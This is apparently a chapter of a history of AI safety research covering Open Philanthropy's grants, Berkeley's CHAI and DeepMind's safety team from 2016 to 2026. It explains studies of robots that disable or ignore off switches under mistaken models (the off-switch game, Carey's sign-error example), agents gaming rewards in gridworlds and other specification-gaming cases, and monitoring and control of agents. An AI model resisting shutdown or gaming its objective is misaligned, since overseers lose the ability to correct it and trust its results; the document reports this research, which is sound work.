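The new grant was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explained that Open Philanthropy usually preferred to provide no more than half, so that grantees stayed independent and funders could coordinate. In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years, combining the judgments of a committee to set the amount. It kept funding agent foundations as a long shot while it built up safety research elsewhere.

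### Recruiting professors and students

In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk to an effective altruism audience, Dewey (2017) explained how Open Philanthropy meant to build the field. He compared a world in which transformative AI came as a surprise, when few people had spent their careers on its risks, with one in which many experts had worked on those risks for years and criticised one another's ideas. He thought a good outcome was much more likely in the second world.

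The people with the right skills for technical work were already in academic machine learning. Dewey wanted them to study reward learning and reliability. In reward learning, a system learns what people want by interacting with them, because few things people care about are as easy to measure as a bank balance. Reliability research deals with distributional shift, one of the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

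A research field needs professors to supervise students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops where they can meet. Each is hard to get without the others, so Open Philanthropy planned to fund them all. It began with grants to professors, including large ones to Russell's new centre at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal. Much of this money would pay for students. It gave other professors small planning grants while its staff talked with them about where their interests overlapped. It planned to add fellowships for PhD students that autumn. Dewey expected many of the best ideas to come from students, who could start early and explore many approaches. He also thought supporting students was among the best ways to prepare in case transformative AI came soon, because PhD students already had many of the necessary skills.

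Open Philanthropy held a workshop for grantees and possible grantees, and Dewey wanted to support more workshops at the big machine learning conferences, where researchers publish most of their important work. He found it easier than expected to agree with researchers on useful projects. Open Philanthropy also extended the plan beyond universities by partnering with OpenAI.

No one can directly test which grants improve humanity's long-term future, so Dewey proposed tracking the size and quality of the AI safety field instead. He admitted that growth might be the wrong goal, but thought it at least gave Open Philanthropy something to measure.

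Size is much easier to measure than quality, and a field can grow without reducing any risk. Open Philanthropy already suspected that some of FLI's grantees had relabelled work they would have done anyway. Dewey spent a lot of time with each professor and student, partly to guard against this and partly because Open Philanthropy's interests were unusual and hard to explain. This may well have prevented some relabelling, but it left a small staff to judge which work counted as safety research.

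Dewey also argued that building the field would still be a good result if alignment turned out to be easier than expected. He did not consider that the field might speed up capabilities research, or train people in methods that would fail on stronger systems, as Yudkowsky predicted. When an audience member asked about slowing AI down, Dewey replied that Open Philanthropy had little power to do so. He added that, in his experience, much safety research needed fairly capable AI systems to work on.

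### A small circle of advisors

The same few people supplied much of the evidence for Open Philanthropy's choice. Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt informed Karnofsky's estimate of when transformative AI might arrive. They and Christiano helped write the paper Karnofsky cited to show that there was useful work to do, and all four assessed MIRI. Karnofsky called Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt close friends, and acknowledged that they were relatively junior and didn't represent AI researchers as a whole. He also shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation of MIRI. Karnofsky listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations, but thought it would be a mistake to ignore what well-informed friends told him.

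Personal ties do not explain the verdict on MIRI very well, because they should have helped MIRI. Dewey had been a MIRI research associate, Christiano had worked with its researchers, and Open Philanthropy considered MIRI part of the effective altruism community. Shared assumptions are a more serious concern, because people who work on deep learning are likely to expect it to matter and to think that safety research should stay close to it. Open Philanthropy described its preference for research "closely coupled" with cutting-edge machine learning as an intuition, and said it remained to be seen what safety work the top labs would produce.

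Deep learning produced the strongest AI systems of the next ten years, so the advisors chose the right technology to prepare for. It was still a guess in 2016 that researchers close to the labs could make that technology safe, and the advisors' correct choice of technology does not show that this guess was right.

Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI had twelve reviewers, but the judgment that agent foundations would do little to reduce the risks of advanced AI came only from the four advisors and Open Philanthropy's own staff. The outside academics were asked mainly about technical quality and progress. Christiano, the advisor who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that he might understand the problem better, and counted this as a reason to doubt its own assessment.

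## The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, 2016–2021

In August 2016, the same month it decided on $500,000 for MIRI, Open Philanthropy gave UC Berkeley $5,555,550 to start an AI safety research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Spread over five years, the grant was worth about $1.1 million a year, a little over twice MIRI's. CHAI's *News* reported the centre's launch, with Stuart Russell as its head, on 29 August.

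Russell's partners at Berkeley were three professors: Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who worked on robots that learn from people or work with them, and Tom Griffiths, a psychologist who built mathematical models of human thinking. His other partners were two professors at Cornell and two at Michigan. Conn (2016) reported in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* that Russell hoped to find excellent PhD students and postdocs and "start training the researchers who will take this forward".

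### Why Open Philanthropy paid for a centre

Open Philanthropy expected the centre to make it much easier for curious researchers to discuss AI safety, learn about it and perhaps make a career of it, and to let researchers already working on safety spend more time on it. It also expected a well-funded centre at a major university to help establish the subject as a normal part of machine learning.

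Open Philanthropy was still studying how philanthropists had built other fields, but it had the impression that successful efforts very often included new academic centres. This is weak evidence that centres work, because unsuccessful efforts may have included them just as often. Russell himself was a stronger reason to support the centre. He had a good reputation in the field, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI.

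Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. He already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the American defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, but had plans for most of it. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy did not wait for the foundation's decision, because such grants were very competitive and the answer was months away.

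With the grant, Open Philanthropy recorded a forecast of a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation. The grant covered only a little over half of that spending, so the forecast also depended on other donors.

Later grants suggest that Open Philanthropy was pleased with CHAI, but they do not show what the centre was spending in 2018. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy added $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. In January 2021 it renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years, more than twice as much per year as the first grant. The renewal was meant to expand research and student training, according to Good Ventures'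 *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. Nick Beckstead, who had led the investigation of MIRI, investigated the renewal for Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures also lists $1,126,160 for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that helps university researchers. The main purpose of that funding was to give CHAI its own computing cluster.

CHAI was a university centre, but it relied heavily on one donor. According to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy had given it more than $17.1 million by June 2022. Among other funders in the same circle, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given almost $780,000 and Effective Altruism Funds just over $120,000.

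### A game in which only the human knows the reward

CHAI's researchers wanted a design that would be safe even if nobody could write down the right reward. Russell had helped develop inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers from someone's behaviour what reward that person is pursuing. A robot could use this method to learn what people want and then act on it.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two flaws in this plan. First, a robot that watched people in the morning might learn to want coffee for itself, when it should learn to get coffee for them. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of maximising the human's reward. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that someone who makes coffee efficiently doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is, or let it try the machine and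 make bad coffee.

Their alternative is a game for two players, a human and a robot, who both receive the human's reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts out knowing only how likely each value is. At each step both players see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other chose. Both get more reward if the robot learns θ, so the robot has a reason to ask questions and pay attention to the answers, and the human has a reason to teach it.

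In their worked example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items. The robot watches and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that the human very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one item of each kind is worth 1. A person working alone would make two staples. But if the human does that here, the robot infers that the human likes staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the human's own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

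More generally, starting with two staples leads to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ), and starting with one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ was exactly 0.5. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if the robot were not there, so it will misinterpret the choices of a person who is trying to teach the robot.

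Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations, using 500 different rewards, in which a robot learned from a demonstrated route across a grid. A simulated human who chose an instructive route taught the robot more than one who went straight to the best spot and stayed there. The simulations involved no real people, and the mathematics assumes that the two players can agree on their strategies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called clearly infeasible in reality.

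Researchers are still working on the limits of passive watching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that even a perfectly rational person's action can leave a watching robot unsure of their goal, if the same action would also be best for a different goal.

### The off-switch game

A robot with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because, in Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". MIRI's earlier work on this problem had at best made a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used a simple version of the cooperative game to find a robot that would prefer to keep the switch working.

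The robot is considering an action but does not know what the action is worth to the human. It can act without consulting the human, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the human always makes the right decision, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average, because the human will stop the robot only when the action would do harm. The robot should therefore leave the switch alone, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

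Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide whether it should act, and that it does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot information about the action's value.

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e in this example, which is better than acting at once when e is below 46%. The robot also has less reason to wait when it is more confident.

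| The robot's belief about the action | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, human never wrong | Value of waiting, human wrong 20% of the time | Waiting is better if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of 10, 30% chance of −20 | 1 | 7 | 4.4 | 46% |
| 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −20 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 9.5% |
| Certain of 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | Never better |

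Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic human, who errs mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × Pr(C)

The slope measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action when it is slightly more valuable. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the quality of the human's judgement. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch were triggered at random.

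They did not want robots to defer to everyone. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not let the toddler switch it off. Designers also can't just make a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is less sure than the evidence warrants will be less useful. The loss in usefulness was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, which suggests that oversight will reduce usefulness more as AI systems take on more complicated decisions.

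### A robot with the wrong model

The robot's choice depends on how often it thinks the human makes mistakes, and it may be wrong about that. If the human errs 2% of the time, the robot that is 95% sure should wait, because waiting is worth about 9.3. But if that robot believes the human errs 20% of the time, it will bypass the switch.

Three of the researchers behind the off-switch game worked on this problem the following year with Smitha Milli, a Berkeley student. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives orders, infers from them what the human wants and then decides whether to obey. One common method of inference picks whichever preferences make the orders most likely. They proved that in their model a robot using this method acts the same way whatever level of human error it assumes. A wrong assumption about human error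 can, however, change what the theoretically optimal robot does.

In simulations, a robot whose model left out something people care about obeyed too rarely, and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed every order. A robot whose model included irrelevant things obeyed more often than necessary but still did well. Milli and colleagues therefore advised designers to include too much rather than too little. They also proposed a trial period, in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain them. If it can't, the robot keeps obeying. The trial period improved the results of robots with incomplete models without worsening those of the others.

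Ryan Carey, whose research MIRI supported, thought an off switch should also work when the robot's own software is faulty. His 2017 paper, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function, which makes it count a large loss as a large gain. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, but it calculates that continuing is best for every value of θ, so it ignores an order to shut down. A trial period may not catch such faults. If the robot's software confuses shutting down with another action, the robot can predict every order perfectly and still never shut down.

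Forcing the robot to obey the switch solved the problem in Carey's first example but failed once the robot could avoid situations where the human could use the switch. Carey wanted a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately and that the robot would have no reason to remove. Carey thought such a system could probably fit into CHAI's framework but did not design one.

Andrew Critch, a CHAI researcher, and David Krueger accepted the objection in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which cites Carey's result that a robot may resist correction if its uncertainty about the reward is badly specified. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the human is imperfect, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, though Carey's examples show that uncertainty is not enough.

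Milli and colleagues had a good reply for the mistakes they modelled, but nobody can list in advance every mistake a programmer might make. The off-switch game also assumes a robot that already tries to maximise the human's utility. Yudkowsky doubted that gradient descent could reliably give a neural network any particular goal, and neither game provides a method for training a network to have this one.

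### Aiming at the mainstream

Russell wanted uncertainty about human preferences to become part of ordinary AI research. He wrote in the *CHAI 2022 Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) that solutions are "irrelevant if they are ignored", and that CHAI sent most of its papers to the most selective AI, machine learning and robotics conferences so that the work would not stay inside a "small and cloistered" safety community. He also made the case to the public in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and in the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021.

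By April 2022 CHAI had nine faculty investigators, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and a staff of five. Its fifth annual workshop, held online in June 2021, drew over 150 people from more than 100 institutions. Russell believed the conference papers had helped make AI safety respectable. As head of the centre he was not a neutral judge, but the conferences accepted the papers, and some chose CHAI's work for talks and awards.

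CHAI's researchers published 54 papers between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. Some, such as "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power", dealt directly with the dangers that worried Bostrom and MIRI. Adam Gleave, a PhD student, and his colleagues had earlier shown that an agent could make a trained opponent fail by behaving in a seemingly random way. But others of the 54 papers presented general methods for improving reinforcement learning, which are closer to capabilities research, so the number of papers overstates the amount of safety research, as it does with FLI's grants.

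### Where the students went

CHAI's *Our People* listed 15 former PhD students in September 2026.

| Type of employer | Former PhD students |
|---|---|
| Leading labs | Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI) |
| Universities | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton), Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford) |
| Nonprofits | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Lawrence Chan (METR), Daniel Filan (MATS) |
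| Other companies | Smitha Milli (Meta), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) |

The five nonprofit employees work for organisations devoted to AI safety. Gleave founded FAR AI, which does safety research, and Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. METR tests what AI models can do, and MATS trains new safety researchers. Shah works on Google DeepMind's technical AGI safety team and Toyer on OpenAI's model safety team. Some of the others have moved further from safety. Milli, for example, studies systems such as the algorithm that ranks posts on Twitter.

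Some of these entries are old, so a few people may have changed jobs since. Not everyone's presence on the list is entirely due to CHAI, either. Sadigh began a PhD in 2012 and finished in 2017, a year after the centre opened. Shah's case fits Open Philanthropy's hopes better. He started a PhD at Berkeley on software that writes programs and joined CHAI in his fourth year. He had become convinced that safe AI was important for reasons unrelated to the centre, but CHAI let him work on it without leaving Berkeley.

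Most of the moves to labs and nonprofits came after 2021. Of the four people now at leading labs, only Shah had finished his PhD by then. Russell counted six departures in 2020 and 2021, four to universities (MIT, Cornell Tech, Stanford and Oregon State), one to DeepMind and one to the self-driving car company Cruise. Two research engineers also left, one for Google Research and the other for a master's degree in Zurich, according to CHAI (2021).

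### CHAI after 2021

Russell still leads CHAI, and its stated purpose has changed little. *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023) again described the aim as turning AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". CHAI's postdocs include Ben Plaut, who studies how models handle unfamiliar inputs, and Michael Cohen, who works on designs and regulations to stop advanced agents from escaping human control. Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist, works on systems that recommend news.

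CHAI planned to invite about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop, held in June 2026 at Asilomar on the California coast. The call for posters in CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) listed 15 suggested topics. One covered both human–AI collaboration and assistance games, the newer name for the cooperative games of 2016. The others included interpretability, AI governance and guardrails for large language models.

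## DeepMind's safety team, 2016–2021

DeepMind started a safety team in 2016, the year CHAI opened at Berkeley. It didn't need a grant from Open Philanthropy, because Shane Legg, one of its founders, already thought advanced AI might be catastrophic, and Google, which owned the company, could easily pay for a few researchers.

### Legg's worry and Google's promise

Legg finished his PhD thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines in 2008 and founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. In a 2011 interview with the website LessWrong, which NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* later retold, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. If people built it badly, he thought the chance of human extinction within about a year was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%",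 though he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

Legg disagreed with MIRI about how to prepare. When the interviewer asked whether researchers should learn to make AI safe before trying to build general AI, he called it a chicken-and-egg problem. Nobody agreed on how human-level AI would work, so he expected purely abstract analysis of its risks to be "very shaky". If he was right, safety researchers had good reason to work near the people building AI.

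Google paid a reported £400 million for DeepMind in 2014 and agreed, as part of the deal, to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the technology. *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (Hurn, 2017) reports that the public learned of the board from a leak. Senior DeepMind staff later confirmed that it existed. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* (2026) quotes a timeline by Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, in which the board held one informal meeting in 2015 and the company then effectively abandoned it. The safety team was a separate, more modest group of employees who did research.

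### The first recruits

By November 2016 the team had hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind has hired AI safety experts to protect us from dangerous machines* (2016). Krakovna had a PhD in statistics from Harvard and had co-founded FLI. Ortega had a PhD in machine learning from Cambridge and applied ideas from information theory and physics to decision-making.

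Leike was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Earlier that year he had worked with two MIRI researchers, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, on a long-standing open problem in game theory, according to the *FHI Annual Review 2016* (2016). So two of the three recruits had close ties to the small institutes that had worked on AI risk before 2016.

In a Future of Life Institute profile, *Victoria Krakovna*, Krakovna said she liked having brilliant colleagues and not having to teach or apply for grants. She also thought that watching up close as AI became more capable helped her do better safety research, an argument much like Legg's. But because general AI did not exist yet, she worried that many of her assumptions about it were wrong and that her work could turn out to be "absolutely useless".

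On his website, Leike described the problems he wanted to solve as "orthogonal to capability". He asked how to design or learn a good objective, how to give agents an incentive to act in people's interests, and how to avoid degenerate solutions. These questions overlap heavily with the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

### Safely interruptible agents

Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had already written "Safely Interruptible Agents", which they presented at a machine learning conference in June 2016. They wanted people or automatic overseers to be able to interrupt a reinforcement learning agent repeatedly without spoiling what it learned (FHI, 2016).

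Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward of 10 for fetching a crate from the yard and 6 for sorting one indoors. On half of its trips outside, it starts to rain, and someone takes control and brings the robot inside before it reaches the crate. Going out then earns 5 on average, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although its owner wants the crates fetched whenever it is dry. The owner meant the interruptions only to protect the robot, but they have also changed which task it prefers.

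Orseau and Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though no one will interrupt it. They proved that one common algorithm, Q-learning, already has this property. Q-learning estimates an action's value as if the agent will make the best possible choice at the next step, so the estimate doesn't account for the chance that someone may take over. A similar algorithm, Sarsa, uses whatever action comes next, including one the overseer forces on the agent. A Sarsa agent therefore learns to avoid places where interruptions happen, but Orseau and Armstrong found a small change that fixes this.

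The proof requires the overseer to let the agent continue some of the time so that it can keep exploring, which doesn't help when a single uninterrupted action could be a disaster. The result also doesn't cover an agent that understands its off switch and has another reason to disable it, a case that Berkeley's off-switch game addressed the same year.

### AI Safety Gridworlds

In November 2017 Leike, Krakovna, Ortega and five colleagues, including Legg, published "AI Safety Gridworlds". They built small worlds, like simple board games, in which an agent moves one square at a time. Each world tests one of eight safety problems. The agent receives a reward, and the researchers keep a separate score, hidden from the agent, of how well it does what they want.

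| Problem | The agent's situation | What the designers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | A square on its route sometimes stops it, and a button disables that square | Leave the button alone |
| Side effects | The shortest route pushes a box into a corner for good | Take a longer route that keeps the box movable |
| Absent supervisor | A shortcut brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present | Avoid the shortcut at all times |
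| Reward gaming | It waters tomatoes, but standing on a bucket makes every tomato look watered | Water the tomatoes |
| Self-modification | Whisky gives a small reward but makes its later moves mostly random | Don't drink the whisky |
| Distributional shift | It learns a path past lava, and the lava then moves | Find the new safe path |
| Adversaries | A friend, an enemy or neither hides a reward in one of two boxes | Adapt to whoever hid it |
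| Safe exploration | It has to reach a goal on an island surrounded by water | Stay out of the water, even while learning |

In the first four problems, the hidden score differs from the reward, so an agent can earn a high reward by doing the wrong thing. In the others, the reward is correct, but the agent has to cope with difficult conditions.

The researchers tested two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow. Rainbow was an improved version of the DeepMind program that had learned to play Atari games. Neither agent solved the problems satisfactorily. On the first four problems, they tended to earn high rewards but low hidden scores, for example by using the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes. Both learned to get past the lava on the training map but did badly when the lava was moved.

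Leike and his colleagues accepted that the test was unfair in one sense, since the agents in the first four worlds did what they were rewarded for. They wanted methods that would help when designers get the reward wrong, such as a general penalty for side effects, and giving a method access to the hidden score would defeat the purpose. The worlds were also so small that a programmer could tailor an agent to pass each test. A failure is therefore more informative than a success, because an agent that fails in such a simple world is unlikely to do better in a real building.

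Krakovna continued the work on side effects in 2018 with a penalty for making it impossible to reach situations that would have stayed reachable if the agent had done nothing. An agent that pushes a box into a corner is penalized because it can never get the box out. She also collected real examples of systems that gamed their objectives, about 60 by 2020. In one, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, but the robot turned the red block over instead of stacking it.

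### Specification, robustness and assurance

In September 2018 Ortega and Vishal Maini, with the rest of the team, divided technical safety into three areas. One of them, specification, means ensuring that a system's behaviour matches what its designers want. They distinguished between what the designers want, the objective the designers write down and the objective the system's behaviour reveals. The robot with the red block satisfied its written objective, but that objective did not match what its designers wanted. A system can also learn to pursue something other than its written objective, which was the failure Yudkowsky expected from gradient descent.

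Robustness means that a system keeps working safely under unexpected conditions or attack. Assurance means that people can monitor and control a running system, for example by reading its internal workings or switching it off. "AI Safety Gridworlds" had only the first two categories, specification and robustness. Assurance matters because designers will probably discover some mistakes in those two areas only after the system is in use.

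### Reward modelling and its recursive step

Leike, Legg and four colleagues set out a longer-term plan in November 2018, in "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling". It built on a 2017 paper by DeepMind and OpenAI researchers about learning from human preferences. In reward modeling, a person judges examples of an agent's behaviour, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. The agent then trains with these predictions as its reward. The person keeps giving feedback during training so that the reward model can learn to give low rewards to any tricks the agent finds.

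This works only if the person can judge the result. Leike and his colleagues gave the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so the person gets help from other agents. One summarises the plot, another checks the spelling, and others assess the characters or the prose. Each helper has a narrower task than the novel-writing agent, and people train it by reward modelling too, using still simpler helpers if needed. The method is recursive because people use the agents they have already trained to evaluate the next, more capable one. It resembles Christiano's proposal to supervise each generation of AI with the help of the last.

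The plan assumes that people's intentions can be learned accurately enough from feedback, and that judging a result is easier than producing it. The second assumption is plausible for a novel or a football match, but less so when the harm is hidden, as in Yudkowsky's example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes and secretly sends radio signals. Errors can also spread, because a helper that writes misleading plot summaries will distort the training of the agent that writes the novel. Leike and his colleagues listed such difficulties and suggested ways to reduce them, but had not tested the recursive scheme on a task that people could not judge without help.

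Later experiments at DeepMind partly support the idea. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that evidence found by another AI helped people a lot when they checked facts in an AI's answers. But when people also saw the AI's reasoning and confidence, they could trust it too much and become less accurate.

### Arrivals and departures

Geoffrey Irving joined DeepMind from OpenAI in 2019 and led work on oversight. At OpenAI he had proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judge decides which is right. Rohin Shah joined from CHAI after finishing his PhD in 2020. Leike, the main author of the reward modelling agenda, left for OpenAI in 2021, little more than two years after publishing it.

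The technical AGI safety group came to include two smaller teams, whose work DeepMind described when it was hiring for both. The Alignment team studied how to prevent an AI from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. Irving's team, Scalable Alignment, tried to make very capable agents do what people want, even when people find it hard to know what they want. This included removing errors and deception that people wouldn't normally notice.

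The team's work was also shifting toward language models. In March 2021 Zachary Kenton, Irving and several colleagues published "Alignment of Language Agents", which applied the team's ideas about misspecified objectives to systems that produce text. Unlike the agents in the 2017 gridworlds, which could only move around a board, a language model could mislead the person giving it feedback.

### Ethics and governance

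DeepMind kept its ethics research separate from its safety research. In 2017 it launched its Ethics & Society unit to study AI's effects on society. DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful* described an ethics team that worked with nonprofits and academics, and a safety team whose partners included Google, OpenAI and the Alan Turing Institute. Another group at DeepMind studied how to prove that neural networks behave correctly, as well as inputs that attackers design to fool them.

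Iason Gabriel, a philosopher, and Laura Weidinger, who studied ethics, worked with safety researchers on the paper on language agents. In December 2021 Weidinger led a survey of 21 ethical and social risks from language models, with contributions from Irving and Kenton. DeepMind was also recruiting researchers on long-term strategy and governance that year, and a leader of its technical safety work welcomed them and wanted to design governance and alignment methods together.

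None of this gave the researchers a formal veto. DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking Google for a legal structure that would make the lab more independent. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks without agreeing to one.

### The team from 2024 to 2026

By August 2024 the Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams had become the AGI Safety and Alignment team. According to *AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind*, it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% by that point in 2024. The team put its size at 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted, which implies roughly 16 to 26 at the start of 2023. Its leaders were Shah, Allan Dafoe, Dave Orr and Anca Dragan, one of the Berkeley professors who had helped start CHAI. Legg was its executive sponsor.

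A rough comparison suggests that Google may have spent about as much on this one team as Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, spent on technical AGI safety. In a February 2025 hiring notice for Google DeepMind, Shah wrote that he was "pretty unsure" whether Open Philanthropy had spent more. He counted only the operating costs of people motivated by AGI safety, and had only skimmed Open Philanthropy's grants. He also thought the team was short of people, and that more computing power would help much less than more staff.

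Shah led the team in July 2026. He and Seb Farquhar described it as DeepMind's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk. Krakovna is still on the team and works on detecting deceptive AI systems, according to MATS's page about her.

The team's work has moved closer to Google's products. As Shah and Farquhar explained, the team used to avoid working on the safety problems of Google's current Gemini models because those problems took a lot of effort and seemed poor guides to future risks. It now thinks today's models resemble the ones that will speed up AI research, so progress on aligning today's models may carry over to those later ones. It also monitors AI agents that Google uses internally. Its interpretability researchers had focused heavily on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a network's internal activity into understandable parts. After mostly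 disappointing results, they moved most of their effort elsewhere, including to simpler detectors that help stop people from misusing Gemini.

The team still works on the safety of systems much more capable than today's. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, wrote that it focused on such systems more than the safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI did. They admitted that this focus had probably made the team late to some useful work on present models. Most of its research on supervising stronger AI now concerns debate, the idea Irving brought from OpenAI. Irving has since left for Britain's AI Security Institute.

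### Influence on the company

The clearest sign of the safety team's influence is Google's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024. It sets out which dangerous abilities Google will test its models for and what protections it should have ready. The team led this work for all of Google, and Shah argued that managers elsewhere in the company would have ignored it if they did not take AGI safety seriously. But the team conceded in 2024 that the framework contained no commitments. Shah opposes binding commitments because the best methods keep changing. For example, a few years ago many safety researchers wanted to train models on more alignment research, but now many would rather filter it out of the training data so that models don't learn how people plan to control them.

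Shah told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that outsiders should think of AI companies as "apathetic" rather than hostile. Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that makes it safer can unexpectedly make something else worse, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. Before each launch, DeepMind tests whether a model will do things like help write a suicide note, and Shah said the company would not launch a model if the results were bad enough. Shah and Farquhar don't mention any launch that the team stopped or delayed.

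The team also advises Google's executives, according to Google DeepMind's job advertisement *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a council, led by Legg, that recommends safety measures and works with the group that reviews projects against Google's AI principles. Google does not publish this advice, so outsiders can't tell how often the executives follow it.

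One failed attempt to change a Google decision is public. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, a member of the safety team, had proposed 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules, and more than 250 DeepMind employees had signed his petition. He recalled in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, written as TurnTrout, that Hassabis referred him to two policy staff, who did not act on the proposal before Google signed. He resigned in June. The military contract was outside the team's technical work, so his failure is weak evidence about the team's influence on how Google trains and tests its models.

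The team's most senior allies may now have less power. In August 2026 Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting to Google's chief executive. Engineers quoted in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) said DeepMind was losing some of its independence, though Google said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. Later that month DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that about 90 people working on AI responsibility would move from DeepMind to the Google division that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared the move would make it harder for the group to identify risks in new models independently.

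## OpenAI's safety team and the $30 million grant, 2016–2018

OpenAI's safety team started even smaller than DeepMind's but had much closer ties to Open Philanthropy. In July 2017 the team consisted of Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both also advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions. That March, Open Philanthropy had announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, far more than it had given any other group working on the risks of AI.

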